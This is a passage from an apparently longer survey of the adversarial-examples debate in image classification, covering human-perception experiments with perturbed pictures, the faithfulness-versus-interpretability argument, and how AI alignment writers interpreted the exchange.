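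Averaged over all perturbation budgets, people's choices matched the direction of the attack about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At the smallest budget, their choices matched it in 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the perturbations. When people classified single pictures, they made few mistakes even at a budget of 16.

The perturbations came from attacks on several networks at once. This probably emphasises patterns the networks share, so perturbations from a single network, like those in the MIT datasets, might influence people less. In another experiment, 396 people preferred perturbations from self-attention networks, the family that includes vision transformers, to those from convolutional networks. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges.

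Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. If so, some non-robust features may influence the decisions of both people and networks, but to different degrees.

### Noticing, influence and recognition

Following the attack in 52% of trials is very different from seeing a cat in an omelette. Someone who recognised a cat in 4% of trials and guessed in the rest would reach 52%, since half of the guesses would match the attack by chance. Someone who never recognised anything but had a slight bias on every trial could get the same score, so we can't tell the two apart from the average.

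A single answer also provides almost no evidence. It would take about 2,500 independent answers for a rate of 52% to be two standard errors above chance. Experiments with hundreds of people can detect an influence that no participant would notice in themselves.

A test of conscious recognition should let people say that they see nothing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test interface that enlarges a handwritten digit or a CIFAR-10 picture and offers ten class buttons and a "Cannot tell" button. Without that button, people who saw nothing would have to guess and would be right one time in ten, which would make weak recognition hard to identify.

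People may also notice that a picture has changed without knowing what the change represents. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey of 330 people who each judged whether 50 bird photographs contained a perturbation. They saw each photograph in its original form and with perturbations at L-infinity budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People did poorly at the smallest budgets, but detected most perturbations at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

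Four out of five pictures in the survey were perturbed, and anyone who always answered "perturbed" would have caught all of them. The low detection rates at small budgets suggest that participants did not do this. They had also seen examples and knew what to look for, unlike someone looking at photographs in everyday life. Still, Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 on smaller pictures, so it is risky to assume that nobody can see perturbations of that size.

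There is little direct evidence about how the brain responds to image changes that people cannot perceive. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used existing brain scans to test network models of areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The perturbations were too small for people to detect in a pilot test. Models made robust had brain-like directions of response, but standard models did not. The researchers note that the effect of such perturbations on the brain itself is unknown.

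The 2023 experiments showed that at least some perturbations affect people, so these are not "imperceptible" in the strict sense of having no effect. The MIT group's argument depends only on the weaker claim that people do not notice the patterns or use them as networks do. The gap between 52% and 85.3% supports that claim.

### Can an explanation be both faithful and meaningful?

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their results that no explanation of a model can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on non-robust features. A faithful explanation describes what the model actually uses, so it would have to include patterns that people cannot understand. Leaving those patterns out would misrepresent the model. They argued that researchers who want interpretable models therefore have to change how they train them, by building in human assumptions about which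 features matter.

Mouton and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer, on a CT slice of a kidney. The adversarially trained network's map concentrated on relevant anatomy and changed little after a small perturbation. The standard network's map looked almost like noise and changed a lot. A doctor would find the first map more reassuring, but the second may accurately describe a network that is right more often on ordinary scans. Mouton and colleagues do not know which kind of network doctors would prefer.

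The argument depends on the claims about use and perception, which have the weakest support. It also assumes that people can't understand a pattern they can't see in a picture. Menn and colleagues made hidden shapes recognisable by averaging perturbations from many networks, and Kumano and colleagues described a noise-like perturbation exactly, as a sum of training pictures. In both cases, people could understand the pattern, but only with analysis.

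Another reply, based on superposition, is that perturbations may look like noise only because they change many overlapping features. If so, a faithful explanation would have to describe those features and their overlaps. It might be complicated, but it would not consist of meaningless patterns. Nobody has yet shown that such an explanation is possible for a large image classifier.

The 2025 study with the bird photographs tried one way of building in human assumptions. During adversarial training, the researchers left unperturbed the parts of each picture that people had marked as belonging to the bird. A ResNet-50 trained this way classified 52.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 34.6% after the usual adversarial training and 73.7% after standard training. Under an attack of 1/255, its accuracy was 42.7%, compared with 27.8% after the usual adversarial training.

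These gains suggest that many useful fragile features lie in places people consider important, such as the fine texture of feathers. But a milder form of adversarial training without human markings did about as well, scoring 53.2% on ordinary pictures and 44.0% under the same attack, so the gains may have come from weakening the training attack rather than from the markings.

### How AI safety writers read the exchange

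A 2019 newsletter on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, covered the paper and all six comments. Its reviewer accepted the MIT group's hypothesis because it explained why networks learn fragile features, which lower the loss, and why attacks transfer between different networks, which learn the same features. He thought Wallace's distillation account was compatible with it. He reasoned that distillation probably works with wrong labels because training on them pushes the new model toward using the old model's features.

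The reviewer was more confident in the hypothesis than the MIT group. He agreed with Nakkiran that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, but expected it to matter little with large, varied datasets and natural tasks. He thought adversarial examples persist in those settings because models use different features from people. Crawford and colleagues' later measurements on CIFAR-10 support this for larger budgets but not for the smallest.

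He also agreed with Gilmer and Hendrycks that the problem extends beyond tiny perturbations, but suggested calling the correlations "fragile" rather than "superficial", because they are real and fail only when conditions change. He doubted Nakano's explanation of style transfer, since a network that avoids features fragile to small perturbations may use features that are fragile in some other way.

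For alignment researchers, the exchange bore on whether a model trained on human judgments learns the concepts behind them. In the tutorial *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment* (2020), Santurkar, one of the paper's authors, attributes much of the brittleness to models solving tasks "quite differently from humans". In a forum discussion about training AI to imitate a human overseer's judgments, one participant asked whether an image classifier trained that way would still be vulnerable. The reply was that it would, because existing classifiers already learn from human labels and are vulnerable for the same reason.

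A later post, *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, develops the comparison with alignment. In both cases, developers try to give a machine a function that exists only implicitly in the human brain. The machine's version agrees extremely well with the human one on ordinary tests, but differs on many inputs that random testing almost never finds. The post says that adversarial changes have virtually no effect on people. This is roughly right for people's final answers, but it overlooks the small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured.

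Another forum writer saw the cause as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. A perturbation budget applies equally to every direction in the space of pictures, but a classifier gives more weight to directions in which natural pictures vary little, because even a small difference there can separate two classes. Goh's linear features had shown the same effect, but this description makes it clearer that people choose the measure by which the change counts as small.

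In a series of posts on interpretability, one writer weighed seven lines of evidence and concluded that adversarial examples are mostly features. He considered the relabelled datasets strong evidence but found attack transfer inconclusive, because networks trained on the same task could share the same mistakes. A reader objected to his treatment of superposition, which could make adversarial examples very common even if they are bugs.

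The writer concluded that researchers should not count on explaining networks entirely through concepts people find intuitive, though he allowed that another kind of full explanation might be possible. His conclusion is more cautious than the MIT group's because it leaves open whether people could come to understand unfamiliar features with the right tools.

The experiments on people raised a different concern. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a co-author of the 2023 study, named targeted manipulation of people as one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. The study showed only that perturbations can make a photograph seem very slightly more like a cat. According to the study, it is still unknown whether they could make a politician seem more trustworthy.
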